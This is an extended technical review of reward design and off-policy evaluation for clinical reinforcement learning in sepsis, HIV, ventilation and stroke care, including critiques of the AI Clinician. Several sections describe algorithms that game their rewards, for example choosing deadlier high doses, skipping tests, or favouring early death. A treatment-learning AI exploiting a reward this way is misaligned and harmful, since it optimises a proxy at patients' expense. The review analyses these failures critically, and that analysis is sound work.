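A learning algorithm needs a reward from the start, but the outcomes that patients value most come late or are never recorded. Many researchers therefore use intermediate rewards, given during treatment, for example when an organ-failure score falls. These rewards make learning easier, but published comparisons do not yet show that the resulting policies are better for patients, because researchers have mostly judged the policies by measures closely related to the rewards.

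### What earlier feedback offers

HIV treatment suits intermediate rewards well, because blood tests show whether the drugs are working years before a patient might die. Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*, learned drug policies from 32,960 patients who had blood tests about every six months. The reward at each visit was

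$$r_t = \begin{cases} -0.7\log V_t + 0.6\log C_t - 0.2\,M_t & \text{if the virus is detectable} \\ 5 + 0.6\log C_t - 0.2\,M_t & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

where $V_t$ is the amount of virus in the blood, $C_t$ is the count of CD4 immune cells and $M_t$ is the number of mutations in the virus. The weights still contain judgements. The bonus of 5 for undetectable virus offsets 25 mutations, although mutations can make later drugs useless. Parbhoo and colleagues also evaluated their policies with this same reward, so their results concern blood tests and mutations and do not measure survival.

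Detecting a treatment effect can also take far fewer patients with a score than with mortality. Suppose one dose lowers the SOFA score by an average of 1 point compared with another, and lowers mortality by 2 percentage points. If SOFA scores have a standard deviation of 3, about 70 patients on each dose are enough to estimate the difference in scores with a margin of error of 1 point. If mortality is around 21%, estimating the difference in mortality with a margin of error of 2 percentage points takes about 3,200 patients on each dose.

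### When the score improves and the patient does not

Like Gottesman and colleagues, *medR* warns against rewarding blood pressure, because a bonus for a mean pressure between 70 and 80 is likely to encourage drugs that raise the pressure directly. It offers no trial evidence for this, but we can see from the arithmetic how it could happen even when the reward also includes survival.

Suppose the reward is +1 for every 4-hour step in that range, with a final reward of +100 for survival or −100 for death, and no discounting. A high dose keeps a patient in the range for all 18 steps and earns 18 points. A lower dose holds the pressure at 66 and earns none of those points. If the high dose kills 5 more patients in every 100, by cutting blood flow to the gut or kidneys, the average final reward falls by 10 points. The high dose still scores 8 points more overall, so the algorithm chooses it.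 The algorithm would prefer the lower dose only if the high dose caused more than 9 extra deaths per 100 patients.

When the reward depends on test results, an algorithm that also orders the tests can improve its reward by not ordering them. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* gives the example of an algorithm that avoids blood tests because they might show a worsening infection. It also describes a study of test ordering in which the reward penalised rising SOFA scores, although ordering a test does not itself change the score. Clinicians test sicker patients more often, so the records made frequent testing look harmful.

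### Penalties that favour an early death

A penalty for every step in intensive care, meant to encourage quick recovery, can make an algorithm favour early death over slow recovery. Suppose the reward is −10 per step, plus 100 for survival or minus 100 for death at the end, with no discount. A patient who dies after 3 steps then has a total reward of −30 − 100 = −130, while one who survives after 30 steps has a total of −300 + 100 = −200.

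This reward gives survival 200 points more than death and subtracts 10 for each extra step, so it ranks survival below death whenever survival takes more than 20 extra steps. This cannot happen if no record exceeds 18 steps, but the same penalty can cause it in a dataset with longer stays.

A less obvious version of this penalty appears in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, which includes a reward based on NEWS2 as a comparison. NEWS2 scores abnormal vital signs from 0 to 20. The reward at each step is the negative of the score divided by 20, except at the last step, where it is −1 for death or 0 for survival. A patient with a score of 12 who dies at the third step gets −0.6 − 0.6 − 1 = −2.2. A patient who survives 18 steps with an average score of 4 gets 17 × −0.2 = −3.4, a lower total than the patient who died.

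A reward can also have the opposite fault and favour longer stays. For sepsis, Parbhoo and colleagues used the predicted log odds of death in hospital as a cost at each step. The log odds are negative when the risk is below 50%, so each step a patient spends at a 10% risk lowers the total cost by 2.2. Their planner looked a fixed five steps ahead, so it could gain little from this, but an algorithm that optimised whole stays could lower the total cost by prolonging them.

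### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of intermediate reward avoids these distortions. As *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* explains, researchers choose any function $\Phi(s)$ of the patient's state, called a potential, and add

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the original reward $R$, where $s'$ is the next state. The policy that is best under $R + F$ is then also best under $R$. Without further knowledge of how patients respond to treatment, no other form of added reward can guarantee this.

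The proof depends on cancellation. Over a whole trajectory, every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero after the trajectory ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and treatment cannot change this term because it depends only on the patient's state on arrival.

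For example, suppose the potential is minus the SOFA score, with no discount, and is zero once the record ends. A patient whose score goes from 8 to 12 to 6 before the record ends receives added rewards of −4, +6 and +6. Another, whose score goes from 8 to 5 to 2, receives +3, +3 and +2. Both totals are 8. The added rewards signal progress along the way, but a policy that improves the score raises its total reward only if more patients also survive.

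Common clinical rewards do not meet the condition. Several sepsis studies, beginning with work by Raghu and colleagues in 2017, add a reward of this form to a final reward for survival:

$$C_0\,\mathbb{1}(\text{SOFA}'=\text{SOFA}>0) + C_1(\text{SOFA}'-\text{SOFA}) + C_2\tanh(\text{lactate}'-\text{lactate})$$

The first term penalises every step in which a non-zero SOFA score stays the same, so the penalties add up over time instead of cancelling. The second term has the right form only if there is no discounting and the last step cancels the final score.

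The third term penalises a rise in blood lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply to the tissues. It applies the tanh function to each change in lactate, which shrinks large changes proportionally more than small ones. If lactate rises by 2 and then falls by 1 twice, the tanh values are 0.96, −0.76 and −0.76, which sum to −0.56. Because the coefficient $C_2$ is negative, the total reward from this term is positive even though lactate has only returned to its starting level.

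Another common reward is the fall in the predicted log odds of death. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* concludes that this also fails the condition, and adds that the predictions depend on how clinicians treated patients. If most patients with a blood pressure of 75 needed little vasopressor and survived, a predictor that uses only blood pressure would give the same low risk to a patient who reaches 75 on a dangerous dose.

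Even a reward of the right form has a weaker guarantee when records are finite. A sepsis record often stops at 72 hours, while the patient is still ill. To keep the guarantee, the last step has to cancel the remaining potential, so in the SOFA example a patient who ends with a score of 15 receives +15. This looks perverse, but leaving it out would reward policies for a low score at hour 72.

The theorem also concerns the best possible policies, and finding them requires knowing how patients respond to every treatment. With data from few patients, an algorithm has to estimate those responses. A well-chosen potential can reduce errors in the estimates, but a poor one can slow learning or lead to a worse policy. Because the potential leaves the original objective unchanged, any faults in a reward for survival alone remain.

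### Seven rewards for the same patients

Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, trained fluid and vasopressor policies with seven rewards on data from 14,012 patients in MIMIC-III. Each reward was a weighted sum of changes in clinical measures, with weights inferred from clinicians' behaviour. A decision-tree method had linked two of these measures, blood oxygen and clotting time, most closely to mortality.

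| Changes rewarded | Estimated return | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA and a shorter version of it | −0.028 | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure, lactate | −0.180 | 17.2% |
| Blood oxygen, clotting time | −0.025 | 14.7% |
| Both SOFA scores, blood pressure, lactate | 0.029 | 14.1% |
| Both SOFA scores, blood oxygen, clotting time | 0.037 | 13.9% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, blood oxygen, clotting time | 0.231 | 11.3% |
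| All six | 0.155 | 12.2% |
| Clinicians' own treatment | −0.029 | 14.5% |

If these estimates were right, the choice of reward would determine whether a policy prevented about 3 deaths per 100 patients or caused almost 3. But Yu and Huang derived the mortality figures from the returns. They estimated each policy's return with a doubly robust estimator, then converted it to mortality using a curve that relates value to deaths under clinicians' treatment. Across the table, each extra 0.1 of return corresponds to about 1.4 percentage points less mortality, so the mortality column mostly repeats the return column and is not an independent check on it.

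The conversion also assumes that raising a patient's predicted value lowers the risk of death, but patients with high values under clinicians' care may have been healthier to begin with. A return of 0.1 also means different things under different rewards, so the ranking could partly reflect the rewards' scales.

The reported 95% margins of 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points are also too narrow. Chance would give a margin of about half a point even if all 14,012 patients had received the policy's treatments, and the margin widens as fewer do. These results are better evidence that the choice of reward affects the estimate than that training a policy on any of the seven rewards would save lives.

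### Ventilator-free days against mortality

*IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared rewards for choosing ventilator settings, using data on 12,572 patients from three databases. Its own reward had three parts for each hour on the ventilator. The first, between 0 and 1, was the weighted share of seven measurements, such as blood acidity and oxygen, that were in a safe range. The second was a penalty of −1, which kept the algorithm from prolonging ventilation to collect more safe-range rewards. The third was proportional to the patient's eventual ventilator-free days. The other reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death.

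The researchers then checked whether the values that the algorithm learned were higher for patients who stayed in the safe ranges and had shorter ventilation:

| Reward | Correlation with safe-range reward | Correlation with length of ventilation |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator-free days and safe ranges | 0.37 | −0.33 |
| Mortality | −0.04 | −0.31 |
| Mortality and safe ranges | 0.04 | −0.33 |

The new reward does better only in the first column, which measures agreement with one of that reward's own components. The last row is more informative, because it suggests that a survival reward of 100 can outweigh the hourly safe-range rewards. The three rewards did about equally well on length of ventilation, which the researchers call their primary objective. The researchers did not estimate how many patients would survive under each policy.

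The hourly reward for ventilator-free days also creates an incentive to prolong ventilation. If all seven measurements are in range, the safe-range reward and the penalty cancel, leaving only this hourly reward. With a 28-day limit and a discount of 0.99 per hour, a survivor ventilated for seven days then yields about 1.7 times as much reward as one ventilated for two. Yousuf and colleagues argue that the hourly reward avoids this problem because it falls to zero as ventilation approaches the limit, but over the first week the extra hours outweigh the fall in each hour's reward. Giving the reward once, at the end, would remove the incentive, but the researchers found that results then depended heavily on the weight they gave it.

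### Keeping mortality for checking

*medR* leaves mortality out of the reward and uses it to choose among candidate rewards. A language model selects important measurements and writes several reward functions of the form

$$r_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1},t+1) - \Phi(s_t,t) - \lambda\,C(a_t)$$

where $\Phi$ is higher for more stable patients, counts old measurements for less and shrinks with time, and $C$ is a cost for treatment. The researchers keep the candidate that best balances three correlations, one of them with a combination of survival and stable SOFA scores. As its formula is written, this combination gives more credit to a patient whose SOFA score stays at 12 than to one whose score falls from 12 to 4.

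The reward has the form used in the shaping theorem, but there is no original reward whose objective it could preserve. When the rewards are summed, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends only on the patient's condition at the end and the cost of treatment. Two records that end at the same hour in the same condition, with the same treatment costs, therefore have equal totals whether the patient stabilised at hour 10 or hour 60. This contradicts the researchers' argument that shrinking the potential over time forces the algorithm to stabilise patients early. In a long record, the final potential is close to zero, so giving as little treatment as possible produces the best total.

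The study covered sepsis, ventilation (2,168 patients) and dialysis (857 patients). The researchers evaluated every policy by weighted importance sampling, using a reward that a different language model had written and that they had not used in training. Higher values are better:

| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clinicians' treatment) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
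| Survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Intermediate only | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Intermediate and survival | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| *medR*, with GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

Scoring every policy with a separate reward is fairer than scoring each with its own, but the separate reward still relies on a language model's output to define good care. It may share assumptions with the rewards that *medR* generates, and it does not measure whether patients lived or recovered. Even on this scale, *medR* was level with the survival reward for dialysis, and its interval for sepsis overlapped with that of a reward based only on SOFA.

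The estimates may also depend on very few patients. The sepsis policy agreed with clinicians on 27.7% of hourly decisions among survivors. If that rate applied to all patients and decisions were independent, only about 12 of the 7,501 patients would have received treatment that matched a deterministic version of the policy for as long as five hours.

### Preferences from discharge summaries

Discharge summaries contain information that a clinical score lacks, such as whether a survivor recovered well or went home dependent on dialysis. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* used a language model to rate 25,370 intensive-care stays from their summaries, on a scale from 1 (a rapid and possibly avoidable death) to 5 (survival with a good recovery). On a sample of 150 summaries, the model gave the same rating as a clinician 72% of the time,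 and two clinicians agreed with each other 74% of the time.

The researchers then trained a neural network to give each treatment step a reward, so that better-rated stays had higher totals. If $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the totals for two stays, the model's probability that the first is better is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}$$

The training gave more weight to pairs with a large difference in rating, and to summaries that described sepsis treatment in detail.

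The learned reward still largely measures survival. Patients' total rewards had a rank correlation of −0.57 with death in hospital. At this cohort's mortality of 15%, the correlation would be only about −0.62 even if every patient had a different total and every survivor had a higher total than every patient who died.

To compare policies, the researchers measured how far clinicians' doses were from each policy's recommendations, then related that distance to outcomes, adjusting for age and initial severity. Each standard deviation of distance from the new policy was associated with 1.62 times the odds of death, compared with 1.65 times for the survival-only and SOFA–lactate policies. Distance from the new policy had stronger associations with recovery. Each standard deviation was associated with 0.84 fewer days free of organ support in the first week, compared with 0.62 fewer for the survival-only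 policy.

The recovery results are not fully independent of the policy's doses or of the reward. A day on vasopressors does not count as free of organ support, and the new policy tended to recommend lower doses. Patients who received a lot of vasopressor therefore received treatment far from what the policy recommended and, by definition, had fewer support-free days. The language model could also use discharge destination, another of the outcomes, in its ratings. Mortality is the clearest outcome, and the new reward had no advantage there.

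A policy that chose doses at random provides a check. In a second cohort of 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, the odds of death were 1.27 times as high for each additional standard deviation of distance from the random doses. This distance may partly reflect the dose a patient received, as in the dose-difference plots that Gottesman and colleagues examined. With five dose levels, a patient who receives no drug is on average 2 levels from a random choice, while a patient on the middle level is only 1.2 away. The check supports the researchers' caution in describing their results as associations.

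### Inferring the reward from what clinicians do

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that clinicians chose treatments well and searches for a reward under which their choices would be the best ones. Researchers then don't have to choose the weights themselves, but many different rewards can explain the same choices. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good, and by the shaping theorem, adding any potential difference to a reward leaves its best policy unchanged.

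*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* describes a 2019 example in which Yu and colleagues inferred seven weights for a reward covering ventilation and sedation. The resulting policy agreed with clinicians on 54.2% of sedative doses. A policy trained with seven equal weights agreed on 53.5%, although the two sets of weights were very different. Both policies agreed with more than 99% of ventilation decisions, but one option was so common that high agreement means little. The inferred weights are therefore not reliable evidence of what the clinicians were trying to achieve.

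Assuming that clinicians choose well also conflicts with trying to learn a better policy than theirs. Researchers could infer the reward only from patients who did well, but that would exclude many of the sickest patients. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* suggests using an inferred reward as a starting point, since a policy that stays close to clinical practice probably has a similar objective.

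In *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2020) instead use past behaviour to limit the choice of reward. They call a reward admissible if the policies it produces perform similarly to past practice and can be evaluated confidently from the available records. They applied this to weaning patients from ventilators. The restriction can exclude rewards whose policies match the treatment of almost no patients in the records. It cannot show that the remaining rewards reflect what patients want, and it may exclude the right reward because the records contain too little evidence about the treatments that reward favours.

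### When a short-term measure can stand in for a long-term outcome

A surrogate is a short-term measure that can replace a long-term outcome. By the standard definition, once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome, so correlation with the outcome is not enough. Blood pressure does not meet this definition if a pressure of 75 carries more risk on a high vasopressor dose than on a low one.

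The definition is even harder to meet when treatment continues after the measurement. Nam, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates*, give the example of two policies that produce identical states until the last step, when one earns 100 and the other nothing. No earlier measurement can distinguish them. The researchers therefore propose a weaker condition, which has to hold only for the two policies being compared:

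$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_e}\left[\sum_{t=h}^{H} r_t \,\Big|\, \tau_{0:h}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\sum_{t=h}^{H} r_t \,\Big|\, \tau_{0:h}\right]$$

Here $\tau_{0:h}$ is the patient's course up to step $h$, excluding the treatments, and $H$ is the last step. Patients with the same early course must have the same expected future under both policies. Old records can then show how the early course relates to the final outcome, provided they include every early course the new policy might produce.

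Suppose a new drug helps more patients improve within five days, and those who improve go on to do equally well on either drug. The condition then holds for this group, even though the new drug has better results overall. The condition fails if 85% of patients with a pressure of 75 on the first day survive under clinicians' care, but only 75% do under a policy that reaches that pressure with higher doses. Estimates from old records would then overstate these patients' survival under the new policy by 10 percentage points. Adding early signs of organ damage to the surrogate might correct this, but only if they appear before step $h$.

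Nam and colleagues tested their method in simulators of HIV and sepsis, where the condition probably did not hold exactly. They combined thousands of complete old trajectories with the first part of 500 new ones. Past records alone are therefore not enough, because the method also needs data from some patients who have received the new treatment.

After a tenth of the full course, the reported errors were 51 to 67 for HIV, where the two policies' true values differed by 68, and 0.03 to 0.04 for sepsis, where they differed by 0.17. The paper labels these as mean squared errors, which would make the typical sepsis error 0.17 to 0.20, at least as large as the difference between the policies. But some entries in the results table look more like plain errors. For example, the error for extrapolating from early HIV rewards is about 404, when the true value is 405. If all the entries are plain errors,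 the sepsis estimates were accurate, but the HIV errors were nearly as large as the difference between the policies.

The researchers also report p-values below one in a million for the difference between their estimates for the new and old policies. That test treats 500 predicted outcomes as if they had been observed, so it does not account for any error in the prediction model, including error from a surrogate that does not meet the condition.

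## Have published treatment policies held up under re-examination?

The choice of reward affects the effective sample size because it shapes the learned policy, and so how many patients received care that matched the policy. In Rhee's stroke study, the policy trained on an ordinary disability reward had an effective sample of 93.6 of the 44,894 patients, or 0.21%. When Rhee changed the reward and retrained with the same algorithm, the effective sample rose to about 1,120 patients, or 2.5%. The larger sample makes the new policy easier to evaluate, but it is no evidence that the policy is better for patients.

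Policy values estimated under different rewards are not comparable, so they cannot show which reward is best. Trying many rewards also makes a false positive more likely, and Rhee tried 14. If none of the 14 resulting policies were better than the clinicians' and the tests were independent, there would be a 30% chance that at least one policy showed a statistically significant improvement. Tests on the same patients are correlated, which lowers that chance, but readers cannot account for the other rewards if only the most successful one is reported.

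### How the AI Clinician was chosen and tested

In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the AI Clinician's treatments had, on average, a reliably higher value than those of human clinicians. They built 500 models, each from a different random 80% of their MIMIC-III patients, and estimated each policy's value on the remaining 20% by weighted importance sampling. They kept the policy with the highest lower confidence bound. This is more cautious than keeping the highest estimate, but it can still select a policy whose estimate is high by chance. If all 500 policies were equally good and the estimates were independent, the highest estimate would typically be about three standard errors too high, so even the lower end of its 95% interval would be above the true value. The real estimates shared patients, which weakens the effect.

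The researchers reported that once they had built enough models, the highest lower bound among them stayed above the clinicians' upper bound. They also used the highest of the clinicians' estimates, which made the comparison stricter. But the highest lower bound cannot fall as models are added, so luck would help produce the same pattern.

They also held one learned policy fixed and re-estimated its value with 500 different models of the clinicians' behaviour. The lower bound on the policy's value exceeded the upper bound on the clinicians' value in 66.4% of these estimates. In the other third, changing the model of the clinicians' behaviour was enough to remove the policy's clear advantage.

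The external test, on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units, guards against luck in choosing among the 500 models, but not against a shortage of patients whose treatment matched the recommendations. Clinicians gave close to the recommended vasopressor dose 58% of the time and close to the recommended fluid dose 36% of the time. If all these matches were independent, both doses would match at 21% of decisions, so about 150 of the 79,073 admissions would match for four decisions in a row, and fewer than one for eight. Real matches are less evenly spread, because patients who never need a vasopressor can match for days, but those patients are also the least ill.

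The researchers softened the policy so that it gave the recommended treatment 99% of the time and split the other 1% among the 24 alternatives. When a patient received one of those alternatives, the policy's probability for it was still about 2,400 times smaller than for the recommended treatment, so softening did little to increase the effective sample size. The bootstrap estimates for the learned policy had a median of 84.5 and quartiles of 84.3 and 87.7. A few heavily weighted patients could produce this lopsided spread. An effective sample size would help show whether they did, but Rhee found none in the paper.

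The other evidence was that mortality was lowest among patients who received doses close to the recommended ones. This is weak support, because Gottesman and colleagues obtained similar curves for random treatment. In a 2019 reply to critics, Komorowski and colleagues also pointed out that they had averaged the difference in dose over each patient's stay, so a patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match. Adding up the absolute differences instead gave a different result.

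### The critique by Jeter and colleagues

That reply answered *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019), which reported that in the original results, never giving fluids or vasopressors had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' treatment in most of the 500 models. The paper attributed this to importance sampling, which gives little weight to patients whom the new policy would have treated differently, including those who died despite good care.

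They mistakenly wrote that this weighting influenced the AI Clinician's training, which used policy iteration, an algorithm without importance weights. The weights did determine which of the 500 policies was kept, so the selection could still have favoured a policy because it disagreed with clinicians about how to treat patients who died.

Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the estimate for never treating was misleading, but denied that the same bias towards healthy patients had inflated the AI Clinician's estimate. They argued that a policy that scored well because of this bias would mostly recommend no drugs, whereas the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave.

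This argument does not settle the question, because the bias comes from which patients' treatment matches the policy. A policy that recommends plenty of vasopressor overall can still match clinicians mainly on mild cases. To check for this, researchers can compare the heavily weighted patients with the rest on severity and length of stay, much as Gottesman and colleagues did for their own policy.

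Jeter and colleagues also tried to recreate the system. They used 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, and 1-hour steps instead of 4-hour ones. Mortality among these patients was 40%. Their best policy had an estimated value of 40, equivalent to a mortality of 30%. But the policy recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure was below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period.

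Komorowski and colleagues rightly objected that this example came from a different model trained on different patients. They added that the patient's own clinicians had tolerated a very low pressure for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, which suggests unusual circumstances. The example is therefore weak evidence about the AI Clinician. The result for never treating is stronger evidence because it comes from the original study.

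The two groups also disagreed about time steps. Within four hours, a patient's pressure can collapse, a clinician can start a vasopressor and the pressure can recover. A summary of those four hours may then show a normal pressure and a vasopressor dose, from which an algorithm could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse and called it an initial compromise with the available data. In 2026, Frost and colleagues found misaligned glucose readings, which shows that the concern was justified, at least for insulin.

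The reply was more successful on the external data. Jeter and colleagues calculated that 83.5% of the patients had sepsis, which would be implausibly high. Their calculation left out more than 900,000 patients who had no antibiotics or no cultures, and including them brings the rate to about 10%. Komorowski and colleagues excluded 331 of the 459 units for incomplete records of fluids and vasopressors. That was reasonable, although the remaining units may differ from those excluded.

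The reply also cited a randomised trial in which earlier vasopressor treatment improved control of shock. This result is consistent with the AI Clinician's tendency to recommend vasopressors over fluids. But control of shock is the kind of short-term measure the researchers had rejected as a reward. They described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and called for prospective testing.

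### How much the recommendations depend on design choices

A policy that reflects how patients respond to treatment should change little when researchers make small changes to how they build it. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (Lu, Shahn and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 7,956 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. The study used a deep Q-network, which learns values with a neural network, so its results do not directly test the AI Clinician's simpler method. The baseline reward was the fall in the predicted log odds of death within 30 days. A recurrent network summarised each patient's history.

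They then changed one choice at a time and recorded how often the policy recommended each dose:

| Version | Share of decisions with no vasopressor |
|---|---|
| Clinicians, 1-hour steps | 84% |
| Baseline policy, 1-hour steps | 40% |
| Different type of recurrent network | 23% |
| No record of earlier treatment | 0% |
| Clinicians, 4-hour steps | 74% |
| Baseline policy, 4-hour steps | 29% |
| Baseline policy with different random seeds | 27% to 48% |

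The result without treatment history plausibly arises because too much fluid or vasopressor can do harm that builds up over time, and clinicians hold back when a patient has already had a lot. Patients who receive more treatment now therefore tend to have had less before, and if the state omits those earlier doses, treatment looks safer than it is. The AI Clinician's state included the fluids and vasopressors already received, so this criticism does not apply to it.

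The effect of the time step is less clear than Lu and colleagues suggest. They describe longer steps as making the policy more aggressive with vasopressors. But a 4-hour step is more likely than a 1-hour step to contain some vasopressor, and the share of decisions with no vasopressor fell by about as much for the clinicians as for the policy. For fluids, the policy changed more than the clinicians did. The baseline policy recommended no fluids at 68% of decisions with 1-hour steps and 32% with 4-hour steps, while the clinicians' share fell from 60% to 51%.

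There is no clinical reason to prefer either of the two recurrent networks, since both are standard ways of summarising a sequence, and the random seed has no clinical meaning. Yet policies trained with different seeds recommended different amounts of vasopressor, and a weighted doubly robust estimator gave them similar values. Some of these policies may be equally good, but if they are not, a doctor could not use the estimates to choose between them. Overall dose frequencies also understate the disagreement, because two policies can recommend a drug equally often but for different patients.

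Lu and colleagues also replaced the short-term reward with one based on survival to one year and the SOFA score at the end of the stay. The new policies recommended high doses of fluid more often and varied more between seeds. One version recommended the top fluid level 40% of the time. The reward may not explain all of this, because the researchers also trained these policies for only 15,000 steps instead of 100,000 and chose among them using the algorithm's own value estimates instead of doubly robust ones.

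The policies from both types of network also differed from clinicians' decisions in clinically worrying ways. They were five to seven times as likely as clinicians to give vasopressors to patients with SOFA scores below 5. They also rarely gave the sickest patients the highest doses of both treatments, though clinicians commonly did. Gottesman and colleagues had seen similar undertreatment with a survival reward, so changing to a short-term reward did not fix it.

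### Random treatment ahead of clinicians

*Position* reports more than 17,000 evaluations, which come from combining 10 policies, 9 measures, 13 groups of patients and 3 rewards, with 5 random seeds for each combination. They all use one sepsis dataset, and four of the nine measures record similarity to clinicians' doses rather than value. The total therefore reflects how many combinations the researchers tried rather than how much independent evidence they had.

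Five of the policies were deliberately naive, such as treating at random, always giving the most drug or never giving any. The table shows estimates under the reward based on NEWS2, the score of abnormal vital signs. Higher values are better, and the clinicians' recorded value was −4.39.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Always the most drug | −4.62 | −0.19 |
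| Never any drug | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| CQL | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| IQL | −5.83 | −0.51 |

Random treatment scored higher under weighted importance sampling than the clinicians, their imitator and two of the three learned policies in the table. The doubly robust estimates are even less believable, since every policy scored far higher than the clinicians. Giving the highest doses of both drugs had an estimated value of −0.19. If a record lasts ten steps, that implies an average NEWS2 score of about 0.4 out of 20, even if nobody dies, which would mean that intensive care patients with sepsis had almost normal vital signs throughout.

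The reward may have contributed to the result for random treatment, because it favours short records. If the patients with the largest weights had short records, a policy would score well without improving anyone's care.

Which policy looked best also depended on the reward. The deep Q-network ranked first most often under the NEWS2 reward, and CQL did under the survival reward. Under a reward based on SOFA and lactate, imitation ranked first more often than any learned policy. Counting first places ignores how close the estimates were, so some of these changes in ranking may be noise. Under the survival reward, though, the learned policies generally beat the naive ones.

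The researchers also recalibrated the model of the clinicians' behaviour, which had helped in earlier work. Here it made the largest importance ratios even larger, and some naive policies still had higher estimated values than the clinicians. These results show that an estimate above the clinicians' value, on this dataset and with these estimators, is too easy to obtain to count as evidence of benefit. They do not show that random treatment is as good as a doctor's.

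### A stroke policy whose gain disappeared

Rhee's study followed patients at 20 South Korean hospitals. The policy chose among combinations of drugs that prevent clots, with or without a statin, once in the acute phase and again at discharge. The final reward was based on the patient's score three months after the stroke on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The reward was the negative of this score divided by 6, with a further 0.3 subtracted for death and 0.1 added for a score of 0 or 1. One version of the reward also subtracted 0.2 if the patient's neurological condition worsened markedly within 72 hours.

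With that version, fitted Q-evaluation put the learned policy 0.0101 above the clinicians, with a p-value of 0.0002. Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's Rankin score from baseline information, and rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. A similar model predicted early worsening. Here are the estimated gains with each combination:

| Final reward | Penalty for early worsening | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
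|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
| Prediction subtracted | Original | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Prediction subtracted | Prediction subtracted | 0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |

Rhee attributes the original gain to "reward-embedded confounding". On this account, the Rankin score mostly reflects how ill the patient was at the start, and the evaluation wrongly counts this as an effect of treatment. Subtracting the predicted score removes this false effect.

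The difficulty is that subtracting a quantity fixed before treatment cannot change the true difference between two policies. Let $b(x_0)$ be any amount that depends only on the patient's condition $x_0$ before treatment. If every patient's reward falls by $b(x_0)$, the value of every policy falls by the same average amount, because the same patients arrive whatever the policy:

$$\left(V^{\pi_e}-\mathbb{E}[b(x_0)]\right)-\left(V^{\pi_b}-\mathbb{E}[b(x_0)]\right)=V^{\pi_e}-V^{\pi_b}$$

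A reward that reflects baseline severity is therefore harmless in itself. If 100 patients arrive with severe strokes, they lower the value of the clinicians' policy and the learned policy equally, so something else must have changed the estimated gain.

The gain may have fallen from the original 0.0101 to the final 0.0025 because the policy changed. Rhee trained a new policy for each reward, and the very different effective sample sizes show that at least some of the policies differed. The two gains therefore may not describe the same treatments.

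The version of the reward with the prediction subtracted also drops the extra penalty for death and the bonus for a good outcome. This change alone would reduce the advantage of a policy that prevented deaths.

The subtracted prediction may not have been fixed before treatment either. Rhee describes the prognosis model's 743 variables as free of treatment information and available at admission. But the paper's appendix lists disability at discharge, length of stay and discharge destination among the variables removed from the same initial set to construct the patient's state. It does not mention removing them for the prognosis model. If they stayed in, the prediction could have included part of the treatment's effect. A drug that reduced disability by discharge would then lower both the predicted and actual scores, and so receive less credit.

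Finally, the estimates may contain error from the regression. The patient's state held 421 variables, fewer than the prognosis model used. If clinicians chose drugs partly on baseline information missing from the state, fitted Q-evaluation would be biased, and subtracting a prediction that used this information could reduce the bias. This would be ordinary confounding from an incomplete state and would not require a new kind of confounding inside the reward.

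The last two rows of the table provide a fairly clean test. They have the same final reward and differ only by a prediction of early worsening, which should not affect any true gain if it uses only baseline information. Yet the estimate moved by 0.0090, almost as much as the original gain and enough to turn an apparent loss into an apparent gain. Rhee gives a p-value of 0.279 for this change, but the two intervals imply a p-value of about 0.06 or less. The change could be due to chance, a different learned policy or regression error.

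In a separate analysis that supports the same conclusion, Rhee fitted one outcome model for patients who received statins and another for those who did not, using 719 of the baseline variables. Subtracting the predicted Rankin score reduced the estimated benefit of statins by 75%. If the models had been accurate, subtracting a function of the same variables would not have changed the estimate, so the models had not adjusted properly for severity. This is unsurprising because 90% of patients received a statin and few comparable patients did not.

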